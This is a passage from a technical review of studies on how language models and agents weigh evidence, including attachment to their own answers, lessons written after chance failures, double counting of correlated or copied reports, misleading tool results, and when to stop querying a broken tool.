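One possible cause of early commitment is that models favor their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this with questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The prompt for the final answer showed the model's first choice in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

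Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, the model never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer about as often with it visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open-weight models, which gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

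Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite error. When the first answer was hidden, advice against it moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, while advice for it moved confidence by roughly the right amount.

Attachment to a first answer probably doesn't explain much of the delegation result. The delegation prompt showed a table of counts and success rates, not the model's earlier replies. It did show that the model had chosen the peers itself, so some attachment to those choices is possible. But a model attached to its first peer should have resisted the calculator's scores, and Qwen followed them.

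The greedy rule also predicts the polarised runs without assuming any attachment. If a greedy agent tries each peer once, there is a 20% chance that only the worse peer succeeds and a 30% chance that only the better one does. In either case, the successful peer gets every later question, so at least half of the runs would end up at one extreme after two questions. To test for attachment directly, researchers could show a model the same table but say that another agent had made the earlier choices. If the model then explored more, having made the choices itself would be part of the cause.

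Attachment could matter more in agents that keep their own messages in context. If an agent writes "the bug is in the parser" after the first failed test, that sentence is still in its context when later results arrive.

### Collecting evidence and interpreting it

An agent that picks the wrong option may have gathered poor evidence or misread good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game that distinguishes these two errors. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, and in each round the game may block up to three of them. The player then names the button it thinks favors red. Only this final answer earns anything.

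A red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Two reds multiply the odds by 3.24, but one green divides them by 5, so one green outweighs two reds. The best strategy is to press the available button that currently looks most likely to be biased, because if it isn't, a green result will soon count strongly against it. A player who follows this strategy and Bayes' rule wins 67.8% of games.

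Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall like this:

sampling loss = best possible success rate − success rate of Bayes' rule applied to the player's own presses

inference loss = success rate of Bayes' rule applied to the player's own presses − player's actual success rate

This resembles Karim and Keon's split between exploration loss and selection loss, but the second part here measures only how well the player used its evidence.

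Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, the models lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. The 46 people who completed the study lost more through inference (5.8 points) than through sampling (1.5). People won about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well.

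In 15-round games at low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons that had only about a 25% chance of being the biased one, given the results so far, which is no better than pressing at random. The button it named at the end had a 52% chance on average. At high effort, these figures rose to 61% and 80%.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter to players' choices to find out whether they gave too much weight to early or late results. A "forgetful" player discounts old results, like the models in the coin tests that gave recent tosses too much weight. A "stubborn" player discounts new results and so commits early. Weak players included both types, while the best weighted all results almost equally. In one game, the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and button A after that. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A at high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort. Reasoning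 seems to reduce both forgetfulness and stubbornness.

A model with good beliefs can still choose badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides regret into a part due to wrong beliefs and a part due to poor choices given those beliefs. In one version of a synthetic task, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a regret of 0.029, of which 0.022 came from poor choices. With medium reasoning, its regret fell to 0.005, almost all of it from wrong beliefs.

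### Lessons written after bad luck

After a task, many agents write a lesson about what went well or badly, then read it before later tasks. If a good decision failed by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating it.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with eleven models and 256 made-up office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task had two tools that cost the same. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted run, one of the tools then either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from this run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.

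Next, a fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the last run and one memory item, which was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact about the task. It then named the tool it would call first. The lesson added no data about the tools beyond what was in the log and the last result. The session didn't run the tool, so this tests how a model responds to a prompt, though the prompt closely resembles what an agent receives between runs.

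After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant fact. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool 5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 3%. The other six models were more strongly affected, and the table shows their results and those of two remedies.

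| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with a note on judging decisions | Lesson from one neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
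| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first remedy added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand and not to treat a single outcome as proof. The second replaced ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures with one set for both, and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. Both helped on average, though not much with Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested them only on failures that were pure chance, so they might also stop a model from learning that a tool has broken.

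Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain some of the difference between lucky successes and unlucky failures. After a failure, they require the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision.

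The lesson also mattered only when the last run had failed. When the last run had succeeded, the same lesson, written after a failure, led the agent to choose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. In one example, Qwen wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other tool in the same run. In the next session, the agent used this as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool. The study did not include a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the reminder of the failure may account for some of the effect.

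The better tool fails in 7 to 20% of runs, and the models then switch about one time in nine, so if a lesson is used once, the mistake would affect only one or two runs in a hundred. But agents can reuse a stored lesson many times, and Nakayashiki didn't test how lessons build up.

### How many failures should be enough

Most of the effect came from tasks whose log had no statement that failures were independent. In those tasks, the lesson raised the models' response to a failure by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points when the log ruled out outages. A possible outage gives a model some reason to switch, so the question is how many failures would justify switching.

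Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, modelled a similar problem in 100 children aged 7 to 10, who tried to open five boxes with 13 keys. The experimenters told the children that each key should match its box in colour, which was false for all but one box, and even the right key sometimes failed. Children often tried a failing key again. Qin and colleagues explained this with a parameter ρ, the child's estimate of how often the right key works. If one rule predicts that a key will open a box and a rival rule predicts that it won't, each failure multiplies the odds of the first rule against the second by 1 − ρ. One failure therefore cuts the odds to a tenth if ρ = 0.9, but only to a half if ρ = 0.5.

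The study doesn't measure how many failures a language model needs. Its language models mostly wrote candidate rules inside a larger program, and in a baseline where a model chose the keys itself, the right key always worked. But the same reasoning applies to Nakayashiki's tools. In one sample prompt, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. If each tool's success rate never changes, one more failure lowers the better tool's Beta-Bernoulli estimate from 83.9% to only 83.5%. The better tool would have to fail 95 times in a row before its estimate fell below the other's.

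The answer is very different if a tool can break. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the better tool has stopped working. A broken tool always fails, while a working one fails about 16% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds of a breakdown by about 6.2. The probability of a breakdown rises to 3% after one failure, 16% after two and 55% after three. Switching makes sense once it passes 28%, which happens at the third failure. A single failure would justify switching only if the agent had already put the chance of a breakdown at about 6%, which is hard to defend when, according to the log, both tools have been stable for months.

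## Repeated reports that come from one source

In most of the tests so far, the observations were independent, so a model had to count each one in full. But tool results often share a source or an error. Several websites may copy one press release, or several readings may come from one badly calibrated instrument. An agent that counts each of these in full double counts the evidence and will be too confident. This error is the opposite of sample-size neglect, so advice that corrects one can cause the other.

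### How much another result adds

Suppose an agent calls a tool twice. If the tool is a deterministic program running on the same input, the second result is identical to the first and adds no information. If the tool takes a fresh sample with independent random error, the second result counts as a full additional observation. If both samples come from an instrument that reads high that day, the second result counts as less than a full observation, because averaging the two readings reduces the random error but not the bias.

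A standard formula gives the value of such results when their errors are normally distributed and equally large, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ:

effective number of observations = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Averaging k independent readings divides the variance by k, but if each pair of readings has correlation ρ, averaging divides it only by k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the instrument's bias accounts for 30% of the variance of a reading, ρ is 0.3, and averaging six readings reduces the variance only as much as averaging 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent ones.

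The second reading adds the equivalent of 0.54 of an independent observation, and the sixth adds only 0.13. A hundred readings are equivalent to 3.3 independent observations, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. So an agent that already has six readings from one instrument would learn more from a single reading on a second, equally precise instrument with an unrelated bias than from any number of further readings on the first.

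Correlation between readings can nearly erase the advantage of having many of them. In the earlier example, compound B's nine readings put its estimated yield at 85.5, ahead of 83.0 for compound A, which had only one reading. But if all nine readings came from one prepared sample of B, they share any mistake made in preparing it. With a correlation of 0.3, they carry only as much information as 2.6 independent readings, and B's estimate falls to 83.2. A bias that affects every compound equally does less harm because it cancels out when the agent compares them.

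### Two sources with three reports each

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well models handle partial dependence. The models answered single prompts and had no tools. Each prompt described a hidden state, either 0 or 1, and two sources, each with its own reading of it. Each source issued three reports, which sometimes misstated the source's reading. Each report, taken alone, was correct 65% of the time.

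The researchers set the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is correct and whether another from the same source is, to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, the three reports err independently, like three separate tests run by one laboratory. At 1, they always agree, so the second and third add no information. The prompts stated the prior and all the other probabilities, so Bayes' rule gave an exact answer for each of the 2,976 cases.

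At a dependence of 0.3, a second report that agrees with the first is worth 0.527 of an independent report, and a third is worth 0.176. From even odds, one report justifies a belief of 65% and three agreeing reports from the same source justify 74%. A model that took the three for independent would say 86%. Further reports could never raise the belief above 75%, because they can only establish what the source's reading was, and that reading is correct 75% of the time. (The formula for normal errors would make the three reports worth 1.88 independent ones instead of 1.70, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no reports.)

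Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reasoned briefly, and their answers were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in all but a few of the 2,976 cases (two for Opus and one for Sol). Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, double counted. It gave three agreeing reports from one source the weight of about 2.6 independent reports when the correct weight was 1.7, and 2.9 when the reports were fully dependent and the correct weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, gave the reports too little weight, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior. The experiment did not vary reasoning within a model, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

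### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues, for example, prompted it to use only the earliest report from each source.

When the reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their error, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, rose by 0.044. Both models started with almost no error, so the instruction typically left them about 21 percentage points from the correct probability.

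The rule caused the harm. Suppose the odds start even and six independent reports are all 1. The odds should then become 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. A model that follows the rule exactly will count only two of the reports and arrive at 78%.

The table compares the errors of three simple calculations with those of Haiku's answers.

| Calculation or model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
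| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Haiku without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Haiku with the instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

With the instruction, Haiku's error was close to the rule's error at every level. Its error therefore rose by 0.0295 when the reports were independent and fell by 0.0302 when they were fully dependent. Haiku followed the instruction about equally often in both conditions (727 and 729 of 744 cases), so a developer who checked only whether it did so would have missed this difference.

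A model can also improve while mostly not following the rule, as Luna did. With independent reports, Luna's answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was just the prior. Its error still fell from 0.0789 to 0.0648.

Two equations explain these results:

improvement = error without the instruction − error with it

error with the instruction = the rule's own error + the effect of departing from the rule

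For a model that obeys exactly, the last term is zero, so the instruction helps only if the model was originally further from the right answer than the rule is. Opus and Sol were originally much closer than the rule, so the instruction made their answers less accurate. Luna was further away, and its departures from the rule tended to be towards the right answer, so it kept some of the possible gain.

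The choice of rule also matters. When the reports were independent, counting the majority of each source's reports would have had less than half the error of counting the earliest one, partly because the earliest report sometimes disagrees with the rest. Shao and colleagues calculated this but didn't test it as an instruction. They tried a gentler note explaining that copies add nothing, that other reports add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note never raised any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku little, reducing its error by only 0.0027 when the reports were fully dependent.

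Two older open-weight models double counted even more than Haiku. When the reports were fully dependent, Gemma 3 27B gave three agreeing reports the weight of 5.5 independent ones, and Qwen2.5-32B gave them the weight of 3.4. The instruction reduced their errors in that condition by 0.043 and 0.078, respectively, but their answers still rarely matched the rule's.

Few real tools come with a stated correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlations with one of four verbal levels of dependence, Opus and Sol still adjusted in the right direction. But they matched the exact answer in only 32% and 44% of 998 cases, respectively, compared with all of them when given the correlations. Nobody could calculate the exact answer from a verbal level, so the drop mostly shows how much the task depends on knowing the correlation.

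### Copies in news and search results

Search agents often find reports that aren't independent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies were agency stories, articles shared among one owner's papers, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many copies.

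The researchers then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, after showing them one or more reports of each claim. The models could not know anything about these people, so three copies of a report should have persuaded them no more than one copy did. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims. The fourth column gives the results when the models also saw a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

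| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models double counted heavily and almost ignored the note. They were also sensitive to outlet names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

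Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but seems to have overcorrected. Three copies of one story contain as much evidence as one report, so the note should have returned the model's acceptance rate to about 64%, not to zero. Part of this drop comes from forcing the model to answer true or false. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and none after three copies with the note. It still gave the labelled copies less credit than a single report, but by a much smaller margin. Someone might also reasonably distrust a story more after learning that many outlets reprinted it without checking it, though the note didn't say that they had failed to check.

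In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested four models on 200 contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For each question, the models read a growing set of documents that opposed their initial answer. The documents were either different real web pages or paraphrases of a single page. All four models changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases (70 to 77% of cases) than after reading the different pages (63 to 68%).

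This comparison may make double counting look more severe than it is. The average question had fewer than five pages on each side, while a language model could write as many paraphrases as the test needed, so the sets of paraphrases may have been larger. Three quarters of the pages were weak evidence by Naphade's own labels, and a paraphrase may also be clearer than text scraped from the web. When different pages did change an answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 pages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. One would expect this difference if a second page adds more than a reworded copy of the first.

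Repetition had less effect when the models began with one document on each side. Different pages added to that pair kept more of their influence on Llama-3.1-70B than added paraphrases did, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their average probabilities. The prompts already contained the documents, so the models couldn't follow a link to see where a page got its facts.

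### One document shown as four results

Search tools can cause double counting without copying any text, because they often cut a long page into passages and return each as a separate result. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured the effect of this splitting in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, a study with 104,402 trials. In their main experiment, four open-weight models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters read evidence on contested questions and chose between two opposite answers.

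In one comparison, 160 words from a single document were shown either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order were the same. In the reverse comparison, merging four passages from four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

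The number of records often mattered more than the amount of information. Showing all 160 words of the document in one record, instead of only 40, raised the probability by 3 to 30 points. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, splitting those 160 words into four records added an even larger increase. A control ruled out prompt length as the cause. Every prompt in it had six slots, with the same labels and total length, and the text filled either one slot or four. The shift was in the same direction in all 16 comparisons.

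The same model can overcount or undercount the same evidence, depending on how a tool formats it. Grouping passages by source before the model reads them prevents both errors only if the software groups them correctly. The model may overcount if the software treats three laboratories that used the same public dataset as three sources, and undercount if the software merges three separate experiments because they appeared on one website. The right grouping also depends on the question, since two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate evidence for another.

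Shao and colleagues' results imply that, even with perfect grouping, a group's weight should depend on how strongly its members are correlated. Giving each group one vote is therefore right only when its members are effectively copies. Code can discount the reports in a group more precisely if it has an estimate of their correlation.

### Why some studies find overcounting and others undercounting

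Not every study finds that repetition persuades models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems and messages that proposed an answer. When a message was repeated word for word, the models largely discounted the repeat, as they should. A different second message that agreed with the first had more effect than a repeat, but the two together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. On a log-odds scale, the shortfall was 39 to 71% of the first message's effect.

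If the two messages were independent, this is undercounting. Kawada and Kellis attribute it to how the models treat any new message. In their arithmetic tests, models gave their existing beliefs only 20 to 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so a second message weakens the influence of the first. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones, which fits the discounting of old tosses in the coin tests. But the prompts did not establish that the messages were independent. If a tool and a user both give 137 as the answer, the user may have read it from the tool, so some discount would be sensible.

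*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) also found that some models distinguish repetition from new evidence. The study presented models with disputes between sources and measured how often a change in the evidence changed a model's choice. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved choices by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same report moved them by 5.7. When the second person relied on a separate observation instead, choices moved by a further 58.7 points. The separate observation added 75.0 points in GPT-5.4 and 42.3 in GPT-6 Sol.

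These figures don't show that the models gave separate evidence the right weight, because the disputes had no correct answer. The effect also depended on what else was in the prompt. In another part of the study, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, making reports independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. Sol followed track records very closely elsewhere in the study, so it may have decided by track record here too.

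*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used copies and model-written summaries to test how closely models that combine reports match an exact Bayesian answer. Shao and colleagues report that the results of this and similar studies vary with the model and the setting. They also report that statements about sources weakened the effect of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, a change of 1 to 3 percentage points from even odds. This is in the same direction as the harm the count-once instruction did to Opus and Sol, but much smaller.

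Some of the disagreement comes from whether the repeats are exact or reworded. In tests by Kawada and Kellis and by Zhang and colleagues, models mostly discounted exact repeats, which are easy to spot. Reworded repeats are harder to spot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim after three differently worded reports. The prompts also differ in how clearly they identify where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues stated this explicitly, while Naphade removed web addresses and publication dates, leaving models with little besides the text to judge by.

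Not all the results fit the explanation that models simply count items. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of false claims after three copies but 44% after ten, and phi4 fell from 90% to 50%. Liu and colleagues, Naphade, and Metales and colleagues mostly measured how much an answer changed when the presentation changed. Only a test with a known posterior, such as Shao and colleagues', can show whether a model gave partly related reports too much or too little weight. In that test, current models' errors differed in both direction and size.

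### Finding out what reports share

An agent has to notice that two reports are related before it can discount them. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. A second method checked whether a later report named people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. It caught most of the models' rewrites but recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source.

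Shao and colleagues cite *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) as showing that a model can recognise that reports share an origin and still fail to allow for it. The study concerns medicine, where several papers often report on a single trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues asked models in one prompt which report had a given relationship to the existing evidence, and in a separate prompt to combine the evidence. They counted it as an error if a model marked a second report of the same trial as independent confirmation. A model that ignored the second report could lose information, though, such as longer follow-up or more detail.

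An agent has more ways to detect repeated reports than a model that reads a fixed prompt. Its log shows whether it ran the same program on the same input or opened the same page twice, and it can follow a citation to the original measurement. But an agent can also create repeated reports itself. If it summarizes a test result and later reads both the summary and the result, it has read the same observation twice. The earlier finding that Gemma 3 12B became more confident on seeing its own previous answer suggests that this repetition could raise an agent's confidence, though that experiment didn't involve tool results.

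The problem grows when several agents read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read one shared feed and reached conclusions about a rumour. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusions. The agents' votes all rested on the same evidence. The paper suggests that agents should pass on a record of which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections they added themselves, so that a later agent can tell whether a report is a new observation or another interpretation of an earlier one.

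## Agents given wrong or useless tool results

Tools can also fail while still returning text that looks normal, for example when a search index is out of date, a program has a bug or a helper model invents a fact. Researchers study this by altering tool results before the agent reads them, so they know which results are false and can tell whether the agent discounts them. Unlike many of the tests described so far, most of these experiments run agents in a real loop, but several use only small models.

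### A wrong first result and a tool that stays wrong

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents questions from HotpotQA, a public set in which each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia pages. An agent had eight steps in which to search, look up a keyword or give its answer. The researchers kept the prompt and settings fixed and changed only what the search tool returned:

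- In the clean condition, it returned the pages the agent asked for.
- In the no-feedback condition, it returned no evidence, so the agent had to answer from memory.
- In the shuffled condition, it returned off-target paragraphs every time.
- In the plausible condition, every search returned a page on a related topic that did not support the answer.
- In the conflicting condition, only the first search returned such a page, and later searches worked normally.

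The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No feedback | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Shuffled | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Plausible | 9.5 | not reported |
| Conflicting | 39.1 | not reported |

Both models did far worse with off-target pages than with no feedback. Such pages are no evidence for any answer, so an agent that weighed them properly would have done about equally well in both cases. A small trial with a calculator showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of maths problems with a working calculator, 52% without one and 14% when the calculator's results were off by about a tenth.

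Part of the harm from shuffled results seems to come from agents continuing to use the tool, and they did not necessarily believe the wrong pages. GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average with shuffled results, so it was probably often still searching when it ran out of steps. In a fact-checking task, shuffled results cut accuracy to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would have done much better, so these agents probably often failed to give a verdict.

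A single wrong result did much less damage. Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.7 points in the conflicting condition, compared with 40.1 in the shuffled one. This counts against the claim that one bad output dominates whatever comes later, but the test was mild because the wrong page was unhelpful and gave no false answer for the later pages to outweigh. In another comparison, however, corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o mostly withstood it.

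Agents could express doubt about bad tool results and still follow them. Qwen2.5-7B often wrote longer and more hesitant text after bad results, and its runs failed more often when the first step contained more hedging. The bad results may have caused both the hedging and the failures.

Removing bad results did not reliably raise scores. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the result if the two versions differed too much. When 70% of the results were corrupt, the filter let none of them through to Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's score rose by only 5.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 4.8. Qwen2.5-7B gained 50 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence but lost about 5 on the other 240, for which it still needed another way to find the answer.

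### One false article at the top of the list

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) ran a harder test of whether one result can dominate. They generated 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Then they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The false article used made-up statistics, studies or quotations to contradict the correct answer, which several other articles supported. Agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, far more than they needed.

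With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models remained highly confident and barely searched more. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, but only a small number took part.

So one bad output can dominate if it gives a specific false answer and appears first. An agent may read the top article and stop before seeing most of the evidence against it, so the effect doesn't show that agents weighed the false article against the true ones and found it stronger. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Wellocate rarely ordered the repeats that would have exposed a lucky reading. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so it is unknown how much of the effect is due to rank. They also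 tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

Newer models have a similar weakness. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, mostly small or mid-sized, by altering the output of three tools: a web search, a helper model that summarised documents and a program that ran code. The table shows how often agents passed on a plausible false result, first in all cases and then only in those where the model had answered correctly without the tool.

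| Tool | All cases | Model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Helper model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These agents gave up more than half of their correct answers even about facts that never change. An agent can have good reason to prefer a search result to its memory when a fact may have changed since its training ended. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that flew earlier without reaching orbit. On a subset of the search questions, four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false answers, including 33 to 40% of those that contradicted their own correct answers.

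In the code test, the researchers multiplied every printed number by a factor and sometimes reversed its sign. The factor didn't depend on the size of the number, so an agent could have exposed the fault by having the program print 2 + 2. Agents often made extra calls when the output was wrong, and some questioned it in their reasoning or wrote down the correct value. They still gave the user the false number, usually without a warning.

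### When to stop consulting a tool

An agent that suspects a tool is broken has to decide how many more results to collect. Statisticians have a standard method for such decisions, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester doesn't fix the number of observations in advance, but multiplies the likelihood ratios together as the results arrive and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are approximately

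upper limit = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

lower limit = 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

Suppose the odds start even and each agreeing result doubles them. Four results give odds of 16 to 1 and five give 32 to 1, so the tester stops at the fifth. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose a working search tool returns something useless half the time and a broken one always does. Each useless result then doubles the odds that the tool is broken. If an agent starts at even odds and gives up once they pass 19 to 1, it should give up after five useless results in a row. If only one tool in ten is broken to begin with, the odds start at 1 to 9 and it takes eight. A single useful result shows that the tool was working at that moment, so the count should start again.

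*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, tested whether agents stop in this way. The agents again had eight actions per HotpotQA question, and a failed search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. Depending on the condition, the tool failed on every search, on none, on only the first one, two or three, or on every search from the third onwards. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether that result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the run.

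Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded labelled a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most then kept searching. The researchers also tried adding a rule to the software around the agent. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. They chose five because it worked best on practice questions, not from a calculation like the one above.

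| Agent | Questions answered unaided after five useless results in a row | Average success, unaided | Average success, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Search-R1 (trained to search) | 29 of 165 | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
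| Claude Sonnet 5 | not available | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The first column covers only tools that always failed, while the success rates average over all six patterns of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 often knew the answer, since it was right on 114 of the 284 questions where the rule made it respond after five useless results. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Its average gain from the rule was too small to distinguish from chance on 100 questions.

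The models were not obviously wrong to continue, because the basic prompt did not tell them that their actions were limited or that giving no answer counted as wrong. When the researchers stated both, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly answered on their last action. With 16 actions instead of eight, they waited for the sixteenth. Waiting is reasonable when calls carry no penalty, and for Qwen2.5-7B it worked better than the rule. A fairer test of stopping deducted 0.05 points for each call and gave one point for a correct answer, but these models still waited until their last action.

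Long runs of useless results occur only late in a task, so an agent that always answers at the sixth step would seem to be responding to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. From the probability of answering when every result so far had looked useless, they subtracted the probability of answering when the latest result had looked useless but an earlier one had looked useful. The difference was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four Qwen and Llama models on their own, and between +0.33 and +0.37 with the rule. An agent that already has useful evidence has a good reason to answer, which lowers the difference. But a separate analysis that accounted for this also found that further useless results did not make the 7 to 8 billion parameter models more likely to stop.

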